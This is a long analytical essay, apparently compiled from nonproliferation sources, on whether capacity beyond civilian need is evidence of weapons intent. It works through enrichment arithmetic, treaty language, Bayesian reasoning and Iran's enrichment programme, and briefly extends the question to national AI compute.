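# Capacity Beyond Civilian Need as Evidence of Weapons Intent, from Enrichment Plants to AI Compute

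## What does it mean for capacity to exceed civilian need?

A plant has surplus capacity when it can produce more than its declared civilian need, which is the demand its owner gives as the reason for having the plant. Governments and weapons inspectors have often taken a surplus as a sign of a second, hidden purpose, as they did with uranium enrichment in Iran and biological and chemical factories in Iraq. The Soviet Union posed the opposite problem, because it hid a biological weapons network inside civilian industry. In a newer version of the argument, a country that gathers far more computing power for artificial intelligence than its companies can use may want the rest for another purpose.

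The argument from excess capacity arises because many technologies are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and weapons uses. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, noted that the prospects for controlling such items depend on how many other applications they have. Biological equipment has a great many. The Congressional Research Service, in *Dual-Use Biological Equipment*, listed fermenters, centrifuges, sterilizers and safety equipment, and said they are found in research laboratories, hospitals and breweries. An inspector learns very little from finding a fermenter, since the same vessel can make beer, a vaccine or a weapons agent.

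Inspectors want to know what a facility's owner plans to do, but they cannot inspect a plan. Goldblat (1997), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, argued that hostile intentions are no more verifiable than any other intentions. Capacity is easier to check because an inspector can count machines, measure a tank or read the rating on a nameplate, and then ask whether the stated civilian use accounts for the total.

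Nuclear inspectors can partly avoid having to prove intent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for and inspects nuclear material under a system called safeguards. For states whose agreements cover all their nuclear material, its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines diversion as removing material from peaceful activities for use in weapons "or for purposes unknown". Missing uranium is therefore enough, and nobody has to show that it went into a bomb. But the definition covers only material. A state that builds a huge plant, declares it and accounts for every gram has diverted nothing, so anyone who still suspects it has to argue from the size of the plant.

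### From a measurement to a motive

Enrichment shows the steps of that argument most clearly because the figures are reliable. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that reactors split for energy, and most power reactors need 3–5%. Enrichment plants raise the uranium-235 share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, which push the slightly heavier uranium-238 outward. Weapons generally use uranium enriched to 90% or more.

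The separative work unit (SWU) is, as Eurostat, in *Separative work unit (SWU)* (2021), defines it, the standard measure of the effort this takes, and engineers give a plant's capacity in SWU a year. Suppose a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of depleted leftovers, called tails. The work is then

SWU = P·V(xp) + T·V(xt) − F·V(xf), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x / (1 − x))

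and xp, xt and xf are the uranium-235 shares in product, tails and feed. No uranium disappears, so F = P + T and F·xf = P·xp + T·xt. World Nuclear University (2025), a training body for the nuclear industry, gives the result for one large reactor of 1 gigawatt. About 140 tonnes of natural uranium become 20 tonnes of fuel at 3.75%, with tails at 0.2%, for roughly 120,000 SWU a year.

Producing a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 90%, takes about 227 separative work units (SWU), compared with 6 for a kilogram of reactor fuel enriched to 3.75%. But a reactor uses tonnes of fuel, far more than the kilograms of uranium needed for a bomb. The capacity that feeds a single large reactor could therefore make about half a tonne of weapons-grade uranium a year if the operator rearranged the machines for the purpose.

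Suppose a country has seven such reactors and an enrichment plant with a measured capacity of 1 million SWU a year. At 120,000 SWU per reactor, the country's declared need is 840,000 SWU a year, which leaves a gap of 160,000. A suspicious neighbour infers from this gap that the country wants the extra capacity for weapons.

Each of these steps can go wrong, most easily the estimate of need. The World Nuclear Association, in *Uranium Enrichment*, puts the yearly requirement of a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor at about 140,000 SWU, because utilities now use more highly enriched fuel. At that rate the seven reactors need 980,000 SWU and the gap shrinks to 20,000. Both estimates are credible, but across seven reactors the difference between them is enough to produce about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, even though an electricity planner would hardly notice it.

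Capacity is also somewhat uncertain. The Chemical Weapons Convention equates a plant's production capacity with its nameplate capacity, the output shown in test runs under conditions set for maximum quantity. Where no such figure exists, as with a new plant that has never run, the convention uses a theoretical output calculated from the design.

Declared need may also be planned rather than current. Utilities order fuel years ahead, and a state may reasonably want its enrichment plant ready before its reactors. According to the World Nuclear Association, Brazil's fuel factory at Resende first aimed to cover 70% of the enrichment needs of one reactor, Angra 1. Its current phase, which runs to 2037, is meant to cover all the needs of the Angra site, including a unit still under construction. Anyone comparing Resende with Brazil's need has to decide whether to count that third reactor. The IAEA's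 *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) is the template for agreements that give inspectors wider information and access. A state that accepts it declares the scale of operations at certain nuclear-related sites and, once its authorities have approved them, its general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years. Inspectors can then compare those plans with what the state builds, though for the first few years there may be little to compare.

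The size of a surplus does not show why a state built it. The state may hope to export, may have misjudged demand, or may plan a military use other than weapons. The IAEA glossary gives naval propulsion as an example of a military activity that safeguards agreements do not prohibit. How strongly a surplus should count as evidence of weapons intent depends on how often states without a weapons programme also build surplus capacity.

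### Too large, too small, or the wrong kind

Excess capacity is only one way a plant can fail to match its stated civilian purpose. In the best-known public use of the argument, the plant was too small.

On 25 September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran had been secretly building a second enrichment plant near the city of Qom. In the American Presidency Project's *Remarks With President Nicolas Sarkozy of France and Prime Minister Gordon Brown* (2009), President Obama granted that Iran had a right to nuclear power that met its people's energy needs, but called the plant's "size and configuration" inconsistent with a peaceful programme. Crail reported in *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* that US officials, in a briefing the same day, said they expected the site to hold about 3,000 centrifuges, against some 50,000 planned for Iran's commercial-scale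 plant at Natanz. The officials said this was too few to make commercial sense but enough for "a bomb or two" a year.

Power reactors need so much more separative work than a few bombs do that a plant can be too small to be useful for electricity but large enough for weapons. Iran had told the IAEA that Qom was a pilot plant for enrichment up to 5%, which would explain its small size. The head of its atomic energy organisation added that Iran had to spread out its facilities because of the threats against it. Dispersal explains the plant's size better than its secrecy, although a state that fears an air strike has some reason for secrecy as well.

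Crail reported that the US government stood by its 2007 intelligence estimate, which concluded that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, and did not regard the Qom plant alone as contradicting it. The government therefore held that the plant did not fit a peaceful programme but did not prove an active weapons programme either. These positions are compatible if Iran was keeping open the option of building weapons, which is roughly how the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, had described the situation that May.

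A plant can also be the wrong kind for its declared use, whatever its size. Some power reactors, such as the Canadian-designed Candu, run on natural uranium. A state whose only reactors were of that type would not need an enrichment plant to fuel them. Similarly, a factory declared as an animal feed plant would raise questions if it had the sealed rooms and filtered air of a laboratory for deadly microbes, even if its tanks were the right volume for the local farms. In Obama's statement, "configuration" refers to this kind of mismatch and "size" to excess capacity.

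The explanation an owner needs to give depends on the mismatch a critic alleges. Export contracts or a reactor programme can explain a plant that looks too large for civilian use. If the plant looks too small, the owner has to point to research, testing or security instead. If the equipment looks like the wrong kind, the owner has to name a civilian process that needs it.

### Capacity, stocks and purchases

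People who talk about a surplus often confuse capacity, stocks and purchases, which inspectors measure differently. Capacity is a rate, in units such as SWU a year. A stock is the amount held on a given day, in kilograms or litres. Purchases are what came in over some period, and the evidence for them is in invoices and customs records, often in another country. The model protocol makes use of this by having exporting states report the quantity and destination of each shipment of listed nuclear equipment, which the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm.

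A surplus of production capacity, stock or imports does not imply a surplus of the others. An idle plant has capacity but no stock, while a trader can hold a large stock without owning a plant. A buyer may also have resold half of the imports shown in customs records.

Surplus capacity can become surplus stock without any military purpose. Centrifuges are expensive to stop and restart, so when demand fell after the Fukushima accident in 2011, enrichment companies kept them spinning. According to the World Nuclear Association, they could sell the extra output or use the spare capacity to extract more uranium-235 from each tonne of feed, which left them with uranium to sell or store.

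A fermenter is a closed tank in which microbes multiply in a nutrient broth. Its capacity is usually given in litres, and the same tank can grow a harmless organism one month and a dangerous one the next. Inspectors have no equivalent of the separative work unit (SWU), the measure of enrichment capacity, for estimating how many weapons a given fermenter volume could supply, because the yield depends on the organism and the operator's skill. Stocks are also a poor guide, since a small sample can quickly grow into a large batch. Goldblat concluded that material accountancy, the main method of nuclear inspection, is not practicable for biological agents.

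### What the treaties prohibit

Two treaties define what they ban partly by whether the quantity fits the purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has 189 member states, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. Its Article I, reproduced by the US National Academies, bars states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise keeping biological agents and toxins when their kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban therefore has no list of forbidden germs. A vaccine laboratory may lawfully keep a gram of anthrax, but it is hard to imagine what would justify a tonne.

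Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention gives little help in judging quantities between a gram and a tonne. Goldblat pointed out that the parties have never agreed how much of any agent a state may need for each permitted purpose, and that they do not have to declare what they hold. An accuser therefore has no agreed figure for what a state needs and usually doesn't know how much it has.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons unless a state intends them for permitted purposes and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Besides civilian uses, the permitted purposes also include protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that do not rely on a chemical's toxicity, so a quantity can exceed civilian need and still be lawful.

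Both clauses concern agents and chemicals, and neither limits the size of a plant. The Chemical Weapons Convention separately defines a chemical weapons production facility, but according to what the plant makes. The definition covers plants for the chemicals on the convention's strictest list, and plants for any other chemical that can be used in weapons and for which the country has no permitted use above one tonne a year. It excludes plants for these chemicals with a capacity under one tonne. A pesticide plant with ten times the capacity a country's farms require would not meet the definition if its product had ordinary uses above one tonne a year, although Article II could cover the excess pesticide once it was made.

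The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty affirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy and does not limit capacity, so a plant's size alone breaks no rule unless a separate agreement sets a ceiling. Under the Model Additional Protocol, the IAEA can request access to resolve a question about a state's declaration, but it normally has to let the state explain first.

### The same question about compute

AI chips are processors that carry out many simple calculations in parallel. Compute, the processing power available for AI, can be measured by the number of chips someone holds or by the number of operations (FLOP) a piece of work uses. The number of chips is closer to a measure of capacity, while the number of operations is closer to a measure of output.

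A cluster is a group of AI chips that work together over a network called the interconnect. Without a fast interconnect, thousands of chips can run separate jobs but struggle to split a single job between them.

Training builds a model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. Frontier training, at or near the largest scale of its time, can occupy a large, tightly connected cluster for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model for users or other programs, and it divides easily into small jobs that can run in different buildings. The same chips can often be used for both training and inference.

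Applying the enrichment plant test to AI means asking whether a country has more compute than its companies and public services can account for, and whether the excess points to military or prohibited work. For uranium, two credible estimates of a reactor's yearly need differ by about a sixth, and even that was enough to make the answer unclear. Nobody has yet had to defend an estimate of a country's AI needs to inspectors. The mismatch might also be in the type of cluster rather than the total compute, or the worrying work might use too little compute to stand out from ordinary commercial use. The biological and chemical weapons conventions define the prohibited purposes that a surplus would be evidence of, but no comparable treaty defines a forbidden use of compute, so anyone who makes the argument about AI must first name the hidden purpose.

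## When is surplus capacity evidence of weapons intent?

Surplus capacity is evidence of a weapons programme only if states with a programme are more likely to have a surplus than states without one.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, makes this exact. In its odds form it is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, with W for "the state has a weapons programme", N for "it has none" and S for "it has surplus capacity",

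P(W|S) / P(N|S) = [P(W) / P(N)] × [P(S|W) / P(S|N)]

where P(W|S) means the probability of W given that S is true. The prior odds compare the chances of a programme and of no programme before anyone measures the plant. They usually start from a base rate, which is how common weapons programmes are among similar states. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a surplus is with a programme than without one. The product of the two is the posterior odds, which take the surplus into account. Odds of 1 to 9 are the same as a probability of 10%.

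### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 100 similar states have a weapons programme, and that surplus capacity exists in 80% of the states with a programme and 10% of those without one. Then 8 states with a programme and 9 without one have a surplus, so the probability that a state with a surplus has a programme is 8/17, or about 47%. In terms of odds, the likelihood ratio is 80/10, or 8, which raises the odds of a programme from 1:9 to 8:9. Although a surplus is eight times as likely in a state with a programme, an accusation based on the surplus alone is still slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

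Now suppose that 60% of the innocent states overbuild. The number of innocent suspects rises from 9 to 54, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.33, and the probability of a programme is 8 in 62, or about 13%. The surplus has raised it by only three percentage points. The guilty states are the same in both cases, so an accuser who explains only why a bomb-maker would want extra capacity has left out the deciding figure, which is how often innocent states overbuild.

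The prior matters just as much, and it depends on which states count as similar. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counts 31 countries that had at least one plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium from used fuel at some time between 1939 and 2012. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, which is about 5% of all states but 29% of those 31. With a likelihood ratio of 8, the posterior is about 28% from the lower prior and 77% from the higher one. Neither prior is quite right, since some states had weapons programmes that failed or that they gave up. Anyone who uses the higher prior also has to estimate how often states with such a plant make it too large, rather than how often states in general do. Governments also start from different priors for friends and rivals, so two governments can agree on the likelihood ratio and still disagree about a country's intent.

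People handle base rates badly even when they know the numbers. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) gives the example of an American pilot in the Vietnam War who identifies an attacking fighter as Cambodian. Tests show that the pilot is right 80% of the time, but 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and the rest are Cambodian. People commonly answer that the plane is 80% likely to be Cambodian. The correct figure is 41%, because in 100 such encounters the pilot would correctly identify 12 Cambodian planes and mistake 17 Vietnamese planes for Cambodian ones. Heuer explains that people tend to ignore a base rate when they can't see it as a cause of the event. The rarity of weapons programmes is easy to ignore for the same reason, since it does not cause any particular state to do anything.

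### When the estimate of need is wrong by a factor of two

The example assumed that observers know each plant's true civilian need, but in practice they only have an estimate.

Suppose that the estimate of a plant's civilian need is correct 50% of the time, half the true need 25% of the time, and twice the true need 25% of the time. Suppose also that every plant's capacity either matches its true need or exceeds it by 50%. When the estimate is correct, observers see all the real surpluses and no others. When it is too low, every plant appears to have a surplus, because even one that matches its true need has twice the capacity it is estimated to need. When it is too high, no plant appears to have a surplus, because even one with 50% too much capacity has only 75% of what it is estimated to need.

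With these errors, observers report a surplus in 65% of the states with a programme (half of 80%, plus 25%) and in 30% of those without one (half of 10%, plus 25%). The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 2.2, and the posterior probability of a programme falls from 47% to 19%. The table gives results for other rates of innocent overbuilding, all with a prior of 10%.

| Innocent states that overbuild | Likelihood ratio, need known | Chance of a programme, need known | Likelihood ratio, need uncertain | Chance of a programme, need uncertain |
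|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 47% | 2.2 | 19% |
| 30% | 2.7 | 23% | 1.6 | 15% |
| 60% | 1.3 | 13% | 1.2 | 12% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 10% | 1.0 | 10% |

The uncertainty weakens the argument most in the top row, where the argument was strongest. It matters less where most innocent states overbuild anyway, because surplus capacity was already weak evidence of weapons intent there.

Observers could avoid false alarms by flagging only plants with more than twice the capacity they estimate is needed. A plant that matches its need would then never be flagged, and the likelihood ratio would return to 8. But observers would notice a real surplus only when their estimate was too low, and would catch 2 of the 10 programmes, compared with 6 or 7 under the looser test. The stricter test is especially poor for enrichment, because a surplus of about a sixth of civilian need was already dangerous in the seven-reactor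 example.

### Diagnostic evidence

Heuer calls evidence "diagnostic" when it helps to choose between explanations. His analogy is a fever, which shows a doctor that the patient is ill but is little help in identifying the illness, because many illnesses cause fever. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio between any two of those illnesses is close to 1.

The book's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* turns the idea into a procedure, which the National Academies have described as perhaps the best known of its kind. The analyst lists every reasonable explanation across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. Taking one piece of evidence at a time, the analyst asks how probable it would be if each explanation were true. Heuer thought people were most likely to skip this step, because they naturally pick a favourite explanation and look for facts that fit it. Most of those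 facts usually fit the rival explanations too, so a long list of them proves little, and he advised analysts to look for facts that don't fit an explanation.

Possible explanations for a surplus include a weapons programme, a planned export business, a demand forecast that turned out too high and a need for naval reactor fuel. Since each of these would lead to extra capacity, the analyst has to look for evidence that only some of them would produce, such as contracts with foreign customers or equipment that isn't needed for the civilian process.

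If 60% of innocent states overbuild, a surplus alone raises the probability of a weapons programme from 10% to 13%. If inspectors then find equipment that is eight times as likely in a weapons programme as in a civilian one, the probability rises to 54%. The equipment alone would have raised it to 47%. Multiplying the likelihood ratios this way is valid only if the two facts are independent given the true explanation. An accuser who cites both a plant's excess capacity and its lack of customers may be counting one fact twice.

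Heuer also warned that analysts tend to see other governments' actions as the result of a central plan, when the cause may be a blunder, bargaining between departments or a badly executed order. An analyst with this bias will underestimate how often innocent states overbuild and so set the likelihood ratio too high. But Heuer cautioned against dismissing deception for lack of evidence, since a competent deceiver leaves little to find. If a weapons programme is well hidden, the absence of other signs is only weak evidence against it, and the size of the plant may be the one thing its owner can't conceal. That gives inspectors a good reason to look at capacity, but it doesn't raise the likelihood ratio.

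### A costly plant and a cheap explanation

One could argue that a state would not pay for expensive enrichment capacity it had no intention of using. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices, which helps to test this argument. As Snyder (2000) summarises the distinction in *Robert Jervis*, signals are statements or acts that an actor can produce "on the cheap", whatever it really intends, while indices are too costly to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. A promise that a nuclear programme is peaceful is a signal, since a state that wants bombs would make the same promise.

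Surplus capacity is an index of ability, because nobody can fake a hall of working centrifuges without building most of it. It would be an index of intent only if building it were harder for an innocent state than for a guilty one. Economists make the same point about signalling games, in which one player knows something about itself, called its type, and the other has to infer it from what the first player does. According to *Signaling Games* (2007), an encyclopedia article, the earliest of these models was Michael Spence's account of education. In Spence's model, employers can infer something about a person's ability from a degree because studying is harder for less able people. If studying were equally hard for everyone, employers would learn nothing from a degree.

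A weapons programme can use extra machines, while a civilian operator loses money on them when they stand idle. If civilian operators always avoided such losses, a surplus would be strong evidence of weapons intent. The evidence is weaker when a state with no weapons intent has another reason to want the extra capacity, such as hoped-for exports or national prestige.

A surplus also mixes Jervis's two categories, because capacity is hard to fake but a government can raise its declared need by announcing ten more reactors. Announcing them costs little, so a weapons programme can shrink its apparent surplus without removing any machines. Reactors under construction are better evidence of civilian need because they cost billions. *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, a conference paper (Fuhrmann 2015), argues that for nuclear programmes in general, a large investment in nuclear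 power should reassure other states, because a state that only wanted bombs would have no reason to pay for it. A sensitive plant without reactors to supply should alarm them.

Fuhrmann then tested whether governments respond to costly signals in this way. He looked at which states with enrichment or plutonium plants became targets in military disputes. Investing in nuclear power, joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty and publicly expressing interest in a bomb each made no detectable difference, but states led by former rebels were significantly more likely to be targets. This is only indirect evidence about what governments believe, since a government can think a rival wants the bomb and still decide not to confront it. But it suggests that a state can't count on real reactors to persuade its enemies that its nuclear program is peaceful.

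### Which technologies suit the argument

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) is about arms control, but it also explains why inferences from capacity work better for some technologies than for others. It sorts 24 military technologies by two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one, which depends on the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it. Integration is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy.

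Military and civilian technology can become easier to tell apart, as happened with rockets. In 1964 the United States wanted inspections at both missile sites and space launch sites to verify a proposed freeze on missiles, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters for missiles and space launches. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American intelligence could tell them apart, and Washington no longer made inspections a condition of agreement.

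Surplus capacity is useful evidence of weapons intent when the military and civilian versions of a technology are hard to tell apart. A battleship is visibly built for war, so observers don't need to compare a country's shipbuilding with its demand for cargo ships. The technology must also have low integration, meaning few civilian uses, because otherwise observers can't estimate civilian need. Enrichment is close to ideal on both counts, because the same centrifuges serve both purposes and nearly all civilian demand comes from reactors that anyone can count.

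Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology in the same class as nuclear technology until 1953, because its military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart but it had few uses overall. Since then it has spread through so much of the economy that they place it in the "dead zone", their term for technologies that are both hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They also put drones, cyber weapons and modern space technology there. They found that arms control had failed for almost everything in this zone, and that the one exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, had serious problems with verification.

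The same two properties weaken the argument from surplus. When a technology has many civilian uses, need is harder to estimate and innocent owners have more reasons to build. Both make surplus weaker evidence of weapons intent, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be hard to tell from civilian AI and to spread through both sectors, which would make it more like biotechnology than enrichment. But their "low" and "high" ratings are judgements based on case studies, and a technology can move between categories, as rockets did.

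### Ability, option and decision

Even a sound inference from surplus capacity may support a weaker conclusion than the accuser draws. A state may be able to make weapons, deliberately keep the option of making them, or have decided to make them.

The ability to build a nuclear weapon is a technical matter. The book chapter *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* defines the question as how quickly a government could develop one if it chose to, which leaves open whether it will. Claims about ability vary a good deal. The chapter quotes Greenpeace as saying that 35 to 40 countries could build a bomb within several months, a number Greenpeace credited to Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA. That is more countries than Fuhrmann and Tkach found had ever owned an enrichment or plutonium plant up to 2012. In 2006 ElBaradei spoke of "virtual nuclear weapon States", a phrase that makes the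 ability to build a weapon sound a little like a decision to build one.

States that keep open the option of building nuclear weapons sometimes want others to notice. According to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a Yugoslav general in 1977 publicly advertised his country's industrial and research capacity, which included reactors and a small plant for separating plutonium. In 1973, Spain showed US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger a study indicating that it could quickly build a weapon with technology it already had, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The article interprets this as a demand for American protection, a use of Spain's weapons potential that did not require building a weapon.

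Surplus capacity is poor evidence of whether a state has decided to build weapons or only wants the option, because both require the same capacity. Suppose that 10% of states have decided to build weapons, 20% want only the option, and 70% want neither. Suppose also that 80% of the states in each of the first two groups have surplus capacity, as do 10% of those in the third. Then among states with a surplus, about 26% have decided to build weapons, 52% want only the option, and 23% want neither. A surplus therefore raises the probability that a state has some interest in weapons from 30% to 77%, but wanting the option is still twice as likely as having decided to build.

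To conclude that a state has decided to build nuclear weapons, observers need evidence of work that a state merely keeping its options open would put off, such as work on the explosive parts of a bomb. American officials made this distinction in the early 1990s, after press reports that Algeria had developed a reactor with Chinese help. Fuhrmann cites a State Department assessment that there was too little information to conclude that the Algerian government had decided on a military programme.

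Such caution can also be wrong. Fuhrmann cites a July 1972 State Department telegram that acknowledged India's advanced nuclear infrastructure but reported that its government had no plans to develop nuclear weapons. India was already preparing a nuclear test, which it carried out two years later.

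## Did Iran's enrichment capacity exceed its civilian need?

In early 2025, Iran's centrifuges could have made only about 60% of the fuel that its one working power reactor, near Bushehr, uses in a year. Western governments have often argued that Iran enriches more uranium than a civilian programme could use, but this comparison does not support them. The same centrifuges could also have made enough weapons-grade uranium for about twelve bombs a year.

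### A year of fuel and a bomb's worth of uranium

Separative work depends on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in the tails. The formula multiplies the weights of the product, tails and feed by V, a value calculated from the uranium-235 share of each. If the tails contain 0.3%, V is 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for natural uranium, which contains 0.711%.

The Wisconsin Project, an American group that studies the spread of nuclear weapons, estimates that Bushehr uses about 21 tonnes of fuel a year. For fuel enriched to 3.6%, V is 3.051, and each kilogram takes 8.029 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves 7.029 kilograms of tails. The work per kilogram is

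3.051 + 7.029 × 5.771 − 8.029 × 4.869 ≈ 4.52 SWU

or about 95,000 SWU for 21 tonnes. The Wisconsin Project's own figure, from an IAEA fuel simulator, is a round 100,000. The same steps for uranium at 90% give 193 SWU per kilogram, so the 25 kilograms that analysts often assume for one weapon take about 4,800 SWU.

*Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025) uses the IAEA's inspection data for February 2025 to estimate that Iran had about 20,600 centrifuges with a combined capacity of 58,763 SWU a year. Advanced models supplied nearly 90% of that capacity.

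| | A year of Bushehr fuel (21 tonnes at 3.6%) | One weapon (25 kg at 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium needed | 169 tonnes | 5.5 tonnes |
| Separative work | 95,000 SWU | 4,800 SWU |
| Time at 58,763 SWU a year | 19 months | 30 days |

Iran's installed capacity was therefore 62% of Bushehr's need, or enough for about twelve weapons a year. Many of the newer machines were not yet running. The machines that were enriching had a capacity of about 43,800 SWU, which is 46% of Bushehr's need, or enough for nine weapons a year.

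Other reasonable assumptions change the numbers but not the pattern. With tails of 0.2%, Bushehr needs about 118,000 SWU and Iran could make ten weapons a year. The Wisconsin Project assumes a 16-kilogram bomb core and a 20% loss in processing, and rounds the total to 4,000 SWU per weapon, which would allow nearly fifteen weapons a year. Bushehr's fuel may also have changed. According to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026), the reactor now uses uranium enriched to 4.5%. At that level, 21 tonnes of fuel would take 131,000 SWU, but richer fuel lasts longer, so 17 tonnes might be enough, which would take about 105,000 SWU.

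The weapons figure is an upper limit. It assumes that Iran would rearrange every centrifuge to make weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium while inspectors watched, and it leaves out the work of building a bomb.

In October 2015 Iran was running about 9,000 first-generation centrifuges, which averaged 0.79 separative work units (SWU) a year each. The Wisconsin Project calculated that they would need 10.7 years to make one year's fuel for Bushehr, but less than two months to make a bomb's worth of uranium if Iran started from its stock of low-enriched uranium. By 2025 the capacity in use had grown about sixfold, which brought it closer to what a fuel programme would need. Judged only by the size of its plants, Iran could therefore have looked more peaceful by building more, even though each new centrifuge also shortened the time it would need to make a bomb's worth of uranium.

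### Why critics still see a surplus

Iran's critics base their case on Russia's existing supply of fuel for Bushehr. The Wisconsin Project cites a ten-year contract covering all of that fuel and concludes that Iran had no present need to enrich uranium for electricity. The World Nuclear Association agrees in *Nuclear Power in Iran*, and adds that Russia agreed in 2014 to build up to eight more reactors and to fuel them for as long as they run.

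Apart from Bushehr, Iran has little civilian demand for enriched uranium. A small research reactor in Tehran uses uranium enriched to 19.75%, partly to make medical isotopes. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation once said the reactor needed 1.5 kilograms of fuel a month. Enriching 18 kilograms a year to 19.75% takes about 700 SWU, roughly 1% of the capacity Iran had in 2025.

Iran had either a shortfall of about 36,000 SWU a year or a surplus of about 58,000, depending only on whether one counts demand that a foreign supplier already meets. Iran gave fuel for power reactors as a reason for its capacity. Critics who call the capacity a surplus are in effect claiming that this reason was insincere, or too weak to justify the expense and the suspicion it raised.

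### Iran's case for making its own fuel

Iran's main argument for producing its own nuclear fuel is that foreign suppliers have let it down before. In 1974, under the Shah, it lent France's atomic energy commission $1.18 billion to help build the Eurodif enrichment plant and received a 10% share, which entitled it to 10% of the output. Eurodif's capacity was 10.8 million SWU a year, so Iran's share would have fuelled eleven reactors like Bushehr. Iran never received any enriched uranium. The revolutionary government cancelled the agreements and stopped paying in 1979, then asked for its share in 1991, and France refused, citing sanctions. Iran has cited the episode ever since. Its complaint is weaker because it broke the contract first, but France's refusal was political.

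Iran could also point to the Tehran research reactor, whose fuel, supplied by Argentina in about 1993, had nearly run out by 2009. Russia and France offered new fuel in exchange for part of Iran's low-enriched uranium, but the two sides disagreed over how much Iran would hand over at once and where the exchange would happen. In February 2010, Iran ordered its own enrichment to 19.75%. By August 2011 it had more of this uranium than the reactor needed, as the head of its atomic energy organisation confirmed.

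A state that distrusts its fuel supplier has good reason to keep a reserve of reactor fuel, and even a plant too small to replace Russia could build one up over several years. Iran did not make such a reserve a priority. Albright and colleagues noted that it had further enriched much of its 2–5% uranium to 60%, which they considered at odds with its stated aim of accumulating power reactor fuel. In February 2025 it held about 3.7 tonnes of 2–5% uranium, roughly a sixth of one year's supply for Bushehr. The stock had grown by about a tonne in the previous quarter, so Iran had not neglected it entirely. How Iran used its enriched uranium is better evidence of its purpose than the number of its centrifuges, because fuel and weapons programmes both need centrifuges, but only a fuel programme would leave so much of its product at 5%.

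Russia has kept Bushehr supplied, and the reactor was still using Russian uranium in November 2026, after two rounds of American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear sites. That doesn't show Iran's distrust of foreign suppliers was insincere in 2000, when it started building at Natanz.

Iran also points to reactors it plans to build. Workers poured the first concrete for a second unit at Bushehr in November 2019, and the World Nuclear Association expects it to start commercial operation in 2028. Iran plans a third unit there and a 360-megawatt reactor of its own design at Darkhovin. In 2024 it also announced four large reactors on the southern coast, without saying what technology they would use. If these reactors need as much separative work per megawatt as Bushehr does, Iran's civilian need depends heavily on which of them are counted.

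| Demand counted | SWU a year | Iran's capacity in early 2025 compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tehran research reactor | 700 | 58,000 more |
| Tehran research reactor and Darkhovin | 35,000 | 24,000 more |
| First Bushehr reactor | 95,000 | 36,000 less |
| Khamenei's stated need | 190,000 | 131,000 less |
| All power reactors running, under construction, planned or proposed | 820,000 | 760,000 less |

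The Darkhovin reactor gives Iran its best argument for a civilian need, because no foreign builder has promised to supply its fuel. But Iran announced the project in 2007, said the design was finished in 2012 and started construction only in December 2022, with the work estimated to take eight years. If Iran built its enrichment plants for Darkhovin, it built them far too early, and even with the reactor running it would have enough spare capacity to enrich uranium for about five weapons a year.

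The figure of 190,000 SWU came from Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, who gave it in July 2014 as the country's eventual need while his government was negotiating limits on enrichment. In June 2018, after the United States had left the 2015 nuclear deal, he told the atomic energy organisation to prepare for the same capacity. In *What are Iran's Real Nuclear Intentions?*, the former Israeli intelligence analyst Ofek (2018) thought the order looked delusional, since Iran had about 19,000 SWU when the deal took effect. He suggested that Khamenei was confused, bragging or counting on a new centrifuge with at least twenty times the output of the old one.

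The figure of 190,000 SWU a year does make sense as a fuel requirement, though. One Bushehr reactor needs 95,000 SWU, and Iran had agreed with Russia in 1992 on a plant with two. The same capacity is enough for 39 weapons a year. A country that enriched the fuel for even two reactors itself would therefore have the capacity for a large arsenal, whatever it intended.

### Fordow and the charge of being too small

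In 2009, the American, British and French leaders revealed Iran's second enrichment plant, near Qom and later known as Fordow. They argued that it was too small for civilian fuel and about the right size for weapons. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), an official explained why a government that wanted the option of a bomb would want a hidden second plant. Inspectors would notice if Iran made weapons-grade uranium at Natanz, and if Iran expelled them, everyone would assume the worst.

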